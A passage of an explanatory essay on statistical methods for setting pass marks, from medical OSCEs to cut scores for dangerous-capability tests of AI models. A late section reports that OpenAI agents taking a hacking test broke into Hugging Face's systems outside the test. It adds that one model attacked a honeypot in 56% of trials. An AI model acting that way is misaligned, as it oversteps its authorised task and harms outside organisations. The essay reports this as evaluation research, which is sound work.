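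The method assumes that the step from fail to borderline is as big as the step from borderline to pass, and likewise for the other ratings, but the steps may not be equal. If the organiser in the invented example had numbered the ratings 0, 2, 3 and 4, because they judged a fail to be far below borderline, the cut would have been 56.9 instead of 52.

### How one examinee can carry the line

If the failing candidate in the example had scored 28 instead of 40, the mean score would fall to 61.6, the slope would rise to 16 and the intercept would drop to 13.6. The cut would then be 13.6 + 16 × 2 = 45.6. This lowers the pass mark for everyone else by 6.4 points because of one candidate who everyone agrees should fail.

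The cut score is a weighted average of all five scores. The failing candidate has a weight of 53%, the two rated 3 have 20% each, and the two rated 4 have just over 3% each. The weights are unequal because the borderline is at the lower end of the line, and when most candidates do well, the few at the bottom determine where that end goes.

If the organiser left out the failing candidate, the cut would return to 52. But they would then have no data below a pass and would have to assume that the line continues in the same direction.

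Outliers matter less in a large examination. Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2010), in *How to measure the quality of the OSCE*, removed them from an examination with 241 candidates, and the overall passing score rose by less than 0.2%. They still advise considering whether to exclude very low scores. An organiser who may exclude such scores should write down the rule beforehand, because doing so usually raises the cut.

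### Checking the line

Pell and colleagues recommend always plotting the scores against the ratings, and they describe several numerical checks as well.

R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1, and Pell and colleagues regard anything above 0.5 as reasonable. A low value means that checklist scores don't match the examiners' ratings well. At a new station on needlestick injuries, R-squared was 0.40, and some students with a fail rating got many of the checklist marks. The checklist gave marks for going through the process, but the examiners were looking for safe decisions, so the medical school rewrote the station.

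A high R-squared may only mean that examiners converted the checklist into a rating, which is more likely if the description of each rating is very detailed. R-squared also doesn't reveal the problem in the invented example. It is 0.98 with the original scores and still 0.98 after the failing candidate's score drops to 28, because a line can nearly always pass close to a single distant point.

The slope is the increase in marks for each step up the rating scale. Pell and colleagues suggest a slope of about a tenth of the maximum mark, though they acknowledge there is no clear guidance on the ideal value. A flat slope means candidates with good ratings score hardly better than those with poor ones. A very steep slope may come from a few candidates who did very badly. The suggested tenth is for a scale with five ratings, so the slope should be somewhat larger on a scale with four. On a test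 out of 100, the example's slope of 12 is therefore unremarkable, but a slope of 16 would be a reason to look at the plot.

The intercept is the score the line predicts for a rating of zero. At Pell and colleagues' medical school, zero means a clear fail, so the organiser can compare the intercept with failing students' scores. On a scale that starts at 1, the prediction for a rating of 1 can be used the same way. A very low intercept with a steep slope suggests that some candidates scored near zero. A high intercept with a flat slope suggests that failing candidates still earn many marks, or that the ratings contain a lot of error.

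Random errors in the ratings also raise the cut if the average candidate is above the borderline. The cut equals ȳ − b(x̄ − borderline rating), and random errors spread the ratings out, which reduces the slope b. In the invented example, a slope of 10 instead of 12 would raise the cut from 52 to 54. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* found this effect in PLAB 2, a practical examination for doctors who trained abroad and want to work in the UK. Differences in how strict the examiners were had made the cuts about 3% higher than they should have been according to the study's model.

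If the average examinee is below the borderline, the same error lowers the cut. This would usually be the case when AI models are tested for a dangerous ability, since most models are on the harmless side of the borderline. The error would then lead to more false positives and fewer false negatives.

None of these three checks reliably detects a strict examiner, because that examiner may give the same candidates both low checklist scores and low ratings. To detect one, Pell and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in scores is between groups of candidates who took different circuits. They prefer a figure below 30% and are concerned by one above 40%. One station had a respectable R-squared of 0.57, but 46.5% of its variation was between groups.

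### Comparing the two methods

The largest disagreement between the borderline-group and regression methods comes from a small examination that Wood, Humphrey-Murto and Norman analysed in 2006. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method and borderline regression*, report that 12 of the 59 candidates at one station were borderline. The pass rate was 69% with the borderline-group cut and 92% with the regression cut. Examiners could rate a borderline candidate "borderline unsatisfactory" or "borderline satisfactory", and all 12 received the second rating. The borderline-group cut was too high because it was the average score of people slightly above the line. The regression cut was probably closer to what the examiners intended.

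Park and colleagues think this upward bias is common when few candidates are borderline. In a class that mostly does well, the borderline group sits in the thin lower tail of the scores, with more people just above it than just below, which pulls up the group's median. Their examination had 107 students and eight stations. The two methods' cuts differed by 2.86 points at the station with the fewest borderline students and by 0.20 at the station with the most. The station with the larger difference also had the widest spread of scores, so the size of the borderline group may not fully explain the difference. Across all eight stations, they found no significant difference between the methods.

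The bias can also lower the cut score. *OSCE Standard Setting* (Smee, Coetzee and colleagues, 2022) compared three borderline methods on an examination for 112 nurses. All the cut scores were between 64% and 65%, but the modified borderline-group method gave the lowest because low scorers in the group pulled down the group's mean.

Homer and colleagues' data also point in this direction. At their typical station, 44% of borderline students scored high enough to pass under regression, so the regression cut must be above the group's median. The borderline-group method, which would pass 50%, would therefore have given a lower pass mark. Homer and colleagues infer the opposite, that the borderline-group method sets the cut too high.

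*Comparing the Borderline Group Method with the Borderline Regression Method* (Chan and Tan, 2023) examines a family medicine examination that Malaysian and Australian bodies run together. The examination had 70 candidates in 2018 and 75 in 2019, with 15 stations each year. The two methods gave almost identical overall pass marks. In 2018, the pass mark was 69.15% with the borderline-group method and 69.47% with regression. In 2019, the marks were 68.74% and 68.76%.

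The two methods differed more at individual stations. At one short consultation in 2019, the borderline-group method gave 63.8% and regression gave 67.4%. At one of the clinical examination stations, the borderline-group method gave the higher mark, 71.3% compared with 68.5%. These gaps largely cancelled out when the organisers added the stations together, which wouldn't happen on a test with a single task. The close agreement between the overall results is also weak support for the pass mark, since both methods used the same ratings.

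The examination board switched to regression mainly because, with so few candidates, a station might have nobody with a borderline rating. The organisers had been keeping Angoff's method as a backup for that case. Regression makes the backup unnecessary, but it still needs enough candidates at different ratings to fit a stable line. Researchers have drawn repeated small samples from larger examinations to find out how many candidates that takes.

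## How few examinees the methods can bear

The standard error of a cut score is roughly how far the cut would typically move if the organiser repeated the examination with other candidates of the same kind. Homer, Pell and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying error in OSCE standard setting for varying cohort sizes*, estimated it for borderline regression by resampling from four OSCEs at two medical schools. Each OSCE had 272 to 327 students and 17 to 21 stations. They drew students at random, with replacement, from one examination to form an imitation cohort of a chosen size, then fitted the regression at every station and added up the station cuts. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of several cohort sizes and measured how much the total varied. The table gives the range across the four examinations, with errors in percentage points of the maximum mark.

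| Students | Error in the overall pass mark | Error in the cut at an average station | Error in R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 to 327 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.6 to 3.5 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 | 0.19 to 0.20 |

The error in the pass mark is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of students, so it doubles when there are a quarter as many students. Homer and colleagues consider it unacceptable below 50 students, because it then approaches the error in a student's own score, which is typically 2 to 3 points. Even an overall error of less than one point matters, because an error in the pass mark affects everybody in the same direction, whereas errors in students' scores go in both directions.

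Errors at individual stations largely cancel out in the total, so the station figures are the better guide to a test with a single task. With 15 examinees, the 95% confidence interval for that test's cut score would extend 10 to 13 points on either side. The borderline-group method is slightly less precise than regression. In the 59-candidate examination that Wood, Humphrey-Murto and Norman analysed, the standard error at a station was about 2.5 points with the borderline-group method and about 2 with regression.

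### Examinations that really are small

Four years later, *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) looked at real small examinations and reached a more optimistic conclusion. It called a station problematic if R-squared was below about 0.4 or if the candidates' marks and ratings were too bunched together to fit a line.

| Examination | Candidates each time | Stations analysed | Problematic | Typical failure rate at a station |
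|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLAB 2, for doctors who trained abroad | 30 to 35 | 3,564 | 5% | 26% |
| Second round for medical students who did poorly in the first | 15 to 55 | 66 | 14% | 18% |
| Physician associates (clinicians who work alongside doctors) | 23 to 26 | 64 | 12% | 12% |

Moreno-López and Hope (2022), in *Can borderline-regression method be used to standard set OSCEs in small cohorts?*, also favoured regression, provided the stations are good. They used three years of dental examinations at the University of Aberdeen, typically with about 20 students per sitting. When examiners used at least four of the five ratings and R-squared was above 0.5, the cut score for a reused station had a standard deviation of about 1 mark out of 25 across years. When examiners used fewer ratings and R-squared was low, a performance that passed one year could fail the next.

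Their simulation is less convincing. They drew simulated cohorts of 20, 150 and 1,000 from their own small classes, and reasoned that the small cohort was good enough if the line fitted it about as well as it fitted the large ones. But a cohort of 1,000 drawn from 20 students repeats each student about 50 times, so it can't show how other students would have scored. Homer and colleagues' resampling is more informative because they drew small cohorts from a large real one.

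Moreno-López and Hope also compared regression with Angoff's method, and in their better examinations the two pass marks were within 5 marks of each other. However, their published formula takes the pass mark from the regression line at the median of the available ratings. On their scale of 1 to 5 that would be 3, which means "satisfactory", while "borderline" is 2. If they applied the formula literally, their regression pass marks were too high and the comparison is hard to interpret.

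The University of Sheffield rejected regression for its physician associate course, which has 20 to 22 students. Gray, Darling-Pomranz and colleagues (2023), in *Managing very small scale objective structured clinical examinations*, call the method "statistically unsound" at that size, on the grounds that studies of small examinations had 50 to 60 students. They didn't test this claim, and one study they cite, Homer and colleagues (2020), includes classes barely larger than their own.

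They did test how to manage without regression. Two examiners watched each of 19 students at each station. One filled in the usual checklist, to which the school applied a cut from Angoff's method. The other decided whether the student couldn't do the task safely, could do it safely, or could do it at a high level. Of the 171 performances at the nine stations with usable data, 72 failed under the Angoff cuts and 33 under direct judgement, but only 20 failed under both. At one station, 17 of the 19 students failed under Angoff and none under direct judgement. An item-centred cut can evidently be far from what examiners think when they watch somebody work. The school decided to keep the direct judgements. Direct judgement works when examiners can judge everyone who will ever take the test, but a cut score is supposed to classify people whom nobody has judged.

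The UK's Royal College of General Practitioners once used the contrasting groups method with cohorts of 10 to 30. The candidates were trainee family doctors who couldn't supply videotapes of their consultations, so they took a 20-station OSCE with simulated patients. Afterwards, every examiner reviewed every candidate's grades for the whole test and decided whether the candidate should pass. The resulting pass mark was consistent across two cohorts. Having every examiner judge every candidate averages out differences in strictness, but the sample of candidates is still small. And because the examiners based their decisions on grades from the test itself, the consistency may only mean that they interpreted the grades the same way each time.

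### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In 2016, Homer and colleagues measured how far the cut would move with other students. In 2020, they mostly checked whether a line fitted the students they had, and a line can fit 15 students well but be in the wrong place for the next 15. R-squared is also unreliable in a group that small. If its true value at a station is 0.6 and its standard error is 0.19, the estimate will often be near 0.4 or 0.8. One of the second-round examinations had only 15 students. The metrics were satisfactory at 11 of its 12 stations, and at the other the line predicted a negative mark for a failing student. The organisers used old pass marks for all 12 because the cohort was so small.

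PLAB 2 allows a more direct check, because it runs about 100 times a year and reuses its stations. The cut for the same station typically varied between sittings with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Homer and colleagues describe this as broadly stable, but it is more than the 3 to 4 points expected from the 2016 resampling for 30 to 35 candidates. One reason may be that a small examination usually has a single examiner at each station. This makes the marks more consistent, which Homer and colleagues estimated in 2016 would lower the standard error by about 20%. But a strict examiner affects the whole day's cut, and resampling that day's candidates can't detect the effect.

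The main explanation is probably how much the candidates differ in ability. The standard error of a regression cut at one station is:

(s/√n) × √(1 + (d/r)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the scores from the line, n is the number of candidates, d is the distance between the average rating and the borderline rating, and r is the standard deviation of the ratings. Suppose s is 8 points and the average rating is one step above borderline. With 20 candidates whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the error is 2.5 points. If the standard deviation is only 0.4, the error is 4.8 points, and the group would need 73 candidates to match the precision of the more varied group of 20.

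The 2020 results partly fit this explanation. PLAB 2 had the highest failure rate and the fewest problematic stations. In a second-round examination with 22 students, an examiner at a knee station used only two of the five ratings, and R-squared was 0.14. The physician associates failed least often but had slightly fewer problematic stations than the second-round students, which fits less well. But failure rates are only a rough guide to spread. The second-round students had all done poorly in the first round, so they were probably more alike than an ordinary class.

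A group of AI models that are all harmless would be like a class in which everybody gets the same rating. Testing more harmless models wouldn't do much to locate the borderline.

### Counted and fitted error rates

With contrasting groups, having few examinees also makes the error rates uncertain. In some of the studies that Jørgensen and colleagues reanalysed, the counted rates differed greatly from the fitted rates.

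In a test of colonoscopy skill, 11 trainees averaged 41.4, 10 experienced doctors averaged 106.9, and the cut score was 93. The fitted curve implied that 44.6% of the experienced doctors would fall below the cut score, but seven of the 10 did. Those seven were also below their group's average, so a few high scores must have pulled it up. The group's standard deviation was 102.5, almost as large as its average. On a simulator for hip-fracture surgery, the novices averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 32, and the cut score was 58. The fitted curve implied that 19.1% of the novices would pass, but none of the 10 did.

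Chance could explain these gaps, so they may not be evidence against the fitted curves. If 19.1% of all novices would pass, a group of 10 would still contain no passes about 12% of the time. If 44.6% of experienced doctors would fail, 7 or more out of 10 would fail about 10% of the time. A true false positive rate of 26% would produce no false positives in a group of 10 one time in twenty. In a group of three, a true rate of 63% would produce none equally often. A developer who tested three dangerous models and found all of them above the cut would therefore have learned very little about how many such models the cut would miss.

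Jørgensen and colleagues found that the two kinds of error rate tended to be closer together in larger groups. They also note that the fitted rates can't make up for a small sample, because they are calculated from the means and standard deviations of the same few people.

### The arithmetic of shrinking groups

Suppose both groups have n members and the same standard deviation, SD. The cut is then the midpoint between the two means. Each mean has variance SD²/n, so the midpoint has variance (SD²/n + SD²/n)/4, or SD²/(2n). The standard error of the cut is the square root of this, SD/√(2n).

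The next table also gives the 95% confidence interval when the organiser has to estimate the SD from the same two groups. The last column is for a test on which the SD turns out to be 15 points.

| Examinees in each group | Standard error | 95% interval | 95% interval if SD is 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 SD | ± 0.14 SD | ± 2 points |
| 50 | 0.10 SD | ± 0.20 SD | ± 3 points |
| 10 | 0.22 SD | ± 0.47 SD | ± 7 points |
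| 5 | 0.32 SD | ± 0.73 SD | ± 11 points |
| 3 | 0.41 SD | ± 1.13 SD | ± 17 points |
| 2 | 0.50 SD | ± 2.15 SD | ± 32 points |
| 1 | 0.71 SD | none | none |

As the groups shrink, the interval widens faster than the standard error because the estimate of the SD also becomes less precise. With one examinee in each group, there is no within-group spread from which to estimate the SD, so the standard error of 0.71 SD cannot be converted into points.

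The cut stops being useful for most purposes somewhere between 10 and 3 examinees per group. If the groups' means are two standard deviations apart, 16% of the higher group falls below a cut at the midpoint. With three examinees in each group, that share rises to 28% if the cut is one standard error too high and drops to 8% if it is one standard error too low. The 95% interval for the cut is then wider than the distance between the two means.

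Extra examinees in the larger group don't make up for a shortage in the smaller one. With n₁ and n₂ members, the standard error of the cut score is (SD/2) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If there is only one dangerous model, this is 0.52 SD with 10 harmless models and still 0.50 SD with a thousand. The thousand harmless models would give an excellent estimate of their SD, but the organiser would have to assume that dangerous models have the same SD.

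The formula also assumes each examinee is a separate draw from the population. If examinees resemble one another, as AI models with a common origin may, the effective number is smaller. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, simulated transferring a cut score from one school test to another, with 90 pupils taking each. At the higher of two cut scores, the typical error was 1.45 marks out of 60 when the pupils were a random sample and 2.18 when they came from only three schools. Since error falls with the square root of the sample size, the 90 pupils from three schools gave about as much precision as 40 chosen at random.

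### Empty groups and groups that don't overlap

If the higher group has no examinees, it has no mean or standard deviation, so the crossing point doesn't exist. The 50% rule also fails, because the share of competent examinees is zero at every score. Logistic regression fits such data best by pushing the probability of competence toward zero at every score, so the probability never reaches 50%.

An organiser with only harmless examinees can still find a score that few of them reach. If their scores are normally distributed, a cut two standard deviations above their mean would flag about 2% of them. This limits false positives, but the false negative rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A score above the cut can show that a model is unusually capable, but not that it is dangerous.

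Even with examinees in both groups, logistic regression has no finite solution if the groups' scores don't overlap, a condition called complete separation. Suppose three incompetent examinees score 40, 50 and 60, and three competent ones score 70, 80 and 90. The model gives the probability of competence at score x as 1/(1 + exp(−b(x − c))), where c is the cut score and b sets the steepness of the curve. Software searches for the b and c that make the observed classifications most probable. With c at 65, the probability of all six classifications is 48% when b is 0.2, 98.7% when b is 1, and 99.99% when b is 2. A steeper curve always fits better, so no finite b is best.

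Some programs give a warning, and others stop after a set number of steps and print a very large slope. The printed cut may still look sensible. For any very steep curve, the best position is halfway between the highest incompetent score and the lowest competent one, here 65. The cut then depends on two examinees, and the other four could have scored almost anything on their own side of the gap without changing the cut.

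Complete separation is weak evidence of a good test when the groups are small, because it often occurs by chance. If two normally distributed populations have means two SDs apart, the midpoint misclassifies 16% of each. Samples of 10 from each will still show no overlap about 9% of the time, and samples of three about 62% of the time.

### What the remedies add

Each remedy for a small sample brings in something that the sample doesn't contain, so the organiser needs a reason to believe it.

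Adding tasks reduces the overall error. Homer and colleagues think this is an inefficient way for a school to improve a small examination, since doubling the length of a test with a reliability of about 0.70 raises it only to about 0.82. The new tasks must also measure the same ability as the existing ones. More tasks don't help if the few examinees are unusual, because they will be unusual on all the tasks.

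If a station has stayed the same, the organiser can combine its results from several sittings. This assumes that the examiners' standards haven't changed either. Moreno-López and Hope found no significant differences between years in means or standard deviations. With 20 students a year, however, such a test would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three.

**Carrying over an old cut.** Homer and colleagues recommend keeping cuts from earlier, larger examinations to use at stations where regression fails. They prefer current data where possible, because station designs, medical practice and examiner training change. In four of the six second-round examinations, regression on the small cohort gave an overall standard about 5% higher than the old cuts did.

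If the test itself has changed, the organiser must first adjust the old cut for the difference in difficulty, which again requires examinees. In Bramley's simulation, expert judges whose estimates of question difficulty had a realistic correlation of 0.6 with the truth had a typical error of 2.07 marks at the higher cut. That error was larger than with 90 randomly chosen pupils but slightly smaller than with 90 pupils from three schools. The simulation overstates the judges' accuracy because it assumes that they get the average difficulty and the spread right. Real judges tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy questions and underestimate that of hard ones.

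**Borrowing a standard deviation.** An organiser with one or two examinees in the higher group could assume that it has the same SD as the lower group. This assumption hardly affects the unweighted cut, but it largely determines where the cut goes once the errors have different weights. In the surgical example with 26 novices and 11 experts, the novices' SD was 96 and the experts' was 52. Using 96 for both would have moved the unweighted cut only from 422 to 415, but it would have raised the estimated share of experts below the cut from 7.5% to 20%. If a false negative were five times as bad as a false positive, the cut would have been 325, below the average novice's score, instead of 384.

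**Penalised regression** changes what the software maximises by subtracting a penalty that grows with the steepness of the curve, so a best fit exists even when the groups don't overlap. In the example with six examinees, the cut stays at 65 whatever the penalty, because the scores are symmetrical, but the slope b depends on the penalty. Suppose the organiser wants the score at which one examinee in six is competent, because a false negative is five times as bad as a false positive. A heavy penalty that gives b = 0.2 puts this score at 57, a light one that gives b = 1 puts it at 63.4, and the organiser can't tell from the six examinees which is right.

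Bayesian methods combine new data with a prior, which is a statement, made before seeing those data, of which values are plausible and how plausible each one is. In *The Bayesian borderline regression method*, Tavakol, Pinner and Doody used the results of a large main examination as the prior for the regression slope and intercept in a small resit. They write that this increased their confidence in the pass marks, but they report neither the pass marks nor the errors, so readers cannot check whether the method improved anything.

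A simplified calculation shows where that confidence can come from. Suppose a large earlier examination gives a cut of 60 with a standard error of 2, and a handful of resit candidates give 70 with a standard error of 5. Weighting each by one over its squared error gives 61.4, with a standard error of 1.9. This looks more precise than either source, but 86% of the weight is on the earlier examination. If the examiners treat resit candidates differently, the true cut for the resit may be well outside the interval around 61.4. Organisers can guard against this by making the prior less certain, but a very uncertain prior has little effect, which leaves them relying on the small sample.

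*In God We Trust, All Others Bring Data* (Leppink, 2020) proposes a Bayesian pass mark that needs no judges and no results from the current class. In its worked example, three earlier classes of 20, 25 and 30 students had between them answered the 100 questions on the test. They got 2,197 of 3,750 answers right, so the estimated average is 58.6%. Leppink multiplies this by 0.8 to get a pass mark of 46.9%. With no earlier answers, the method starts from an average of 50% and gives a pass mark of 40%.

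Leppink accepts that priors heavily influence results in very small samples, such as three classes of five, and argues that thousands of answers avoid the problem. Thousands of answers do help to estimate the average, but the multiplier of 0.8 sets the standard, and it comes from the belief that average medical students are competent and that borderline ones are about one SD below them. On a test of dangerous ability taken mostly by harmless models, a cut at 80% of the average score would probably classify most of them as dangerous.

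## Whether AI models can serve as the reference groups

The old objection to using AI models as reference groups was that nobody knew of a dangerous model. By late 2026, that was still true in some domains but not in others.

### The models developers have classified

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help novices create known threats, and a Critical one can help experts develop dangerous new ones.

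Anthropic draws similar lines for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. A model with CB-2 capability can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

Developers publish these classifications in system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model. The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

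| Domain | Threshold | Models the developer places there |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI High | Several since February 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI Critical | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI High | At least seven, including all the models above |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI Critical | None |
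| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic CB-1 | Several, including Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic CB-2 | None |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI High | GPT-6.2 Astra |

An organiser who wants a cut score for Critical cybersecurity capability therefore has three models for the higher group, all released by one company within three months. For new biological weapons, the higher group is still empty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its November model, Mythos 5.2, falls short of CB-2, but he asks what higher number would have changed the verdict.

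OpenAI has provisional marks for its four tests of Critical biological capability. It based three of them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them was difficult. This is closer to an item-centred method, since the experts had no Critical model to look at.

### Labels applied as a precaution

A reference group should contain only models that belong in it, but developers apply many of the biology labels without being sure that the models meet the threshold. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says that laboratory uplift studies may change this conclusion. Anthropic finds it difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1. It justifies the label for Mythos 5.1 by saying that the model is generally more capable than earlier ones, which it had already "conservatively treated" as CB-1. Later models can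 therefore receive the label without anyone confirming that the first one met the threshold. Anthropic also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place, which is a reasonable use of its staff but leaves the labels uncertain.

A developer can decide that safeguards are worthwhile without believing that the model is dangerous. If it treats false negatives as five times as bad as false positives, safeguards are justified whenever the chance of danger is above one in six. Out of 12 models that only just exceed that chance, about two would be dangerous, so an organiser who put all 12 in the higher group would fill it mostly with harmless models.

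These extra members usually lower the cut. Suppose dangerous models average 80 on a test and clearly harmless ones average 40, with equal spreads, so the cut is 60. If half of the models in the higher group are actually harmless and average 60, the group's mean falls to 70 and the cut falls to 55. A lower cut is safer for a dangerous ability, but the organiser can't tell how far the cut has moved. If the organiser also weights false negatives five times as heavily as false positives, they build in the same caution twice.

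OpenAI's cybersecurity label for GPT-6 Astra is firmer, because the company concluded that the model meets the Critical threshold. Labels from different companies or dates still may not be comparable. OpenAI's Critical level in biology and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern new weapons, but their definitions differ. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so labels from before and after the change may refer to different thresholds.

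### Labels based on the same tests

OpenAI bases its High label in biology largely on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. It sets a cut score for each test from the scores or answers of human experts. The table shows how three GPT-6 models did. The system card also gives Astra's scores with refusals counted as correct, because the model may know an answer it declines to give.

| Test | Mark for High | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct | Sol | Luna |
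|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Suppose an organiser wants a cut score for the virology test and uses the models labelled High as the higher group. A score above 31% was one of OpenAI's reasons for applying that label, so the calculation would tend to produce a cut score consistent with 31%. This is the same mistake as letting driving instructors see the test marks before they sort their learners into groups.

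The labels don't follow automatically from the marks. Sol and Luna reach only two of the four marks, yet OpenAI treats both as High. Astra reaches a third mark only when refusals count as correct. OpenAI evidently weighed the evidence as a whole, but it knew the scores when it did so. It also suspects that two of the four tests are becoming too easy to be useful, so the same scores may count for less next time.

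The organiser could avoid the circularity by taking the labels from one kind of evidence and setting the cut on another. OpenAI's cybersecurity assessment of Astra provides some evidence of this kind. Its experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, along with common research tools and up to 64 subagents. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

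These experts resemble the driving instructor because they watched the model do something close to what the threshold describes. An organiser could use their verdict to label Astra, then look at its score on a separate hacking test. But the system card describes this assessment only for Astra, and the models in the lower group would need the same assessment. Otherwise, a model might be in the lower group only because nobody gave it 41 hours with a browser.

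The verdict is also open to question. The threshold requires success against many well-protected systems, but OpenAI gives details of only two. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main test. Two sets of experts could reasonably classify Astra differently, depending on what they count as "hardened".

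### Judging models by what they have done

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened outside the test, so a label based on it wouldn't depend on the agents' scores.

The incident shows that those agents, with the tools and freedom they had, could break into at least one real organisation, but not that they could break into many hardened systems. It therefore gives only a lower bound on their capability, and that bound may be below the Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still described the company's previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical.

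A model that can break into a system may not try to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks together with a honeypot, a bait target that they could attack instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 56% of the tests. Astra, which took no part in the break-in, never did. An organiser who sorted these two models by conduct would put Sol in the dangerous group and Astra in the harmless group, although Astra is much better at hacking.

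Harmful conduct can therefore justify putting a model in the higher group, as long as what the model did was at least as hard as what the threshold describes. An organiser who relied on incidents would have a few certain members of the higher group but none of the lower group, because good conduct can't justify putting a model there.

### The gap between one release and the next

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main test, and Astra solved 86. If Sol is the only examinee in the lower group and Astra the only one in the higher, the groups are completely separated, and any cut from 35 to 86 classifies both correctly. The midpoint is 60, but the data give no reason to choose it over 40 or 80.

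The gap arises because capability often jumps from one major release to the next. If developers classify the newest models as dangerous and the older ones as not dangerous, the line falls between two releases, and no model scores in between. A regulator deciding what to do with a model that solves 60 challenges would then find no similar model in either group.

When labels follow release dates, almost any test on which AI has improved will also separate the groups. OpenAI's system card includes HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to health questions. Astra scored 64.7 on it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both scored 60.8. A cut score of 62 would separate Astra, which is rated Critical in cybersecurity, from the other three, which are rated High, but a health test should not be used to regulate hacking ability. A clean separation between old and new models is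 therefore poor evidence that a test measures the dangerous ability.

Smaller models help to separate capability level from release date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol almost three weeks after Astra but rated it High in cybersecurity, not Critical. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day and rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement. An organiser should look for pairs like these, though very few exist so far, because a difference in their scores can't simply reflect general progress between two dates.

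In biology, recent models have the opposite problem: their scores are too close together. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 55% on the virology test, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Even Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-6 models, scored 49% when OpenAI ran the test. These scores are all far above 31%, so the lower group would have to be older or much weaker models. That would bring back the gap and the confusion with release dates.

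### Models that aren't separate examinees

Running the same model again doesn't add an examinee. Suppose the true scores of dangerous models have a standard deviation of 15 points, and one model's score varies by 5 points from run to run. With three models and one run each, the standard error of the group's mean is 9.1 points. With 100 runs each, it is still 8.7. The extra runs let us estimate these three models' scores very precisely, but they provide no information about how other dangerous models would score.

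Two names can also refer to one examinee. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the 5.2 pair as one underlying model too.

Models from one family are separate examinees only in part. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, use the same types of data and training as GPT-6 Astra. If this training happens to make one of them unusually good at a test, the others will probably be unusually good at it as well. When every family has the same number of models, the number of independent models that would carry the same information about the average is:

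n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family. With 12 models in three families of four and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 12/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 3.5.

A correlation of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in scores lies between families. The organiser can average that part over only three families, and the other 20% over all 12 models. Adding more models to the same three families could never raise the effective number of models above 3/0.8, or 3.75, while adding a fourth family of four would raise it to 4.7. The 0.8 is an assumption, but even at 0.5 the 12 models would count as only 4.8 independent models.

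If each reference group had 12 such models, and the two groups came from different families, the standard error of the cut score would be 0.38 SD. With 24 independent models, it would be 0.20 SD. The error would be larger if the same three families supplied both groups, because a family whose training suits the test would raise both groups' means and therefore the midpoint between them. It would be 0.52 SD if each family's advantage were the same in both groups.

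OpenAI's three Critical models are arguably a single family. If the correlation between them is 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 independent models. They may be enough to set a cut score for OpenAI's next model, but they offer little help with a model that another company trained differently.

### Making more examinees

Developers could fill the gap with snapshots, the copies of a model they save during training. Anthropic already runs its threshold tests on several snapshots of a model. Early snapshots should generally be weaker than the finished model, so their scores could fall between those of two releases.

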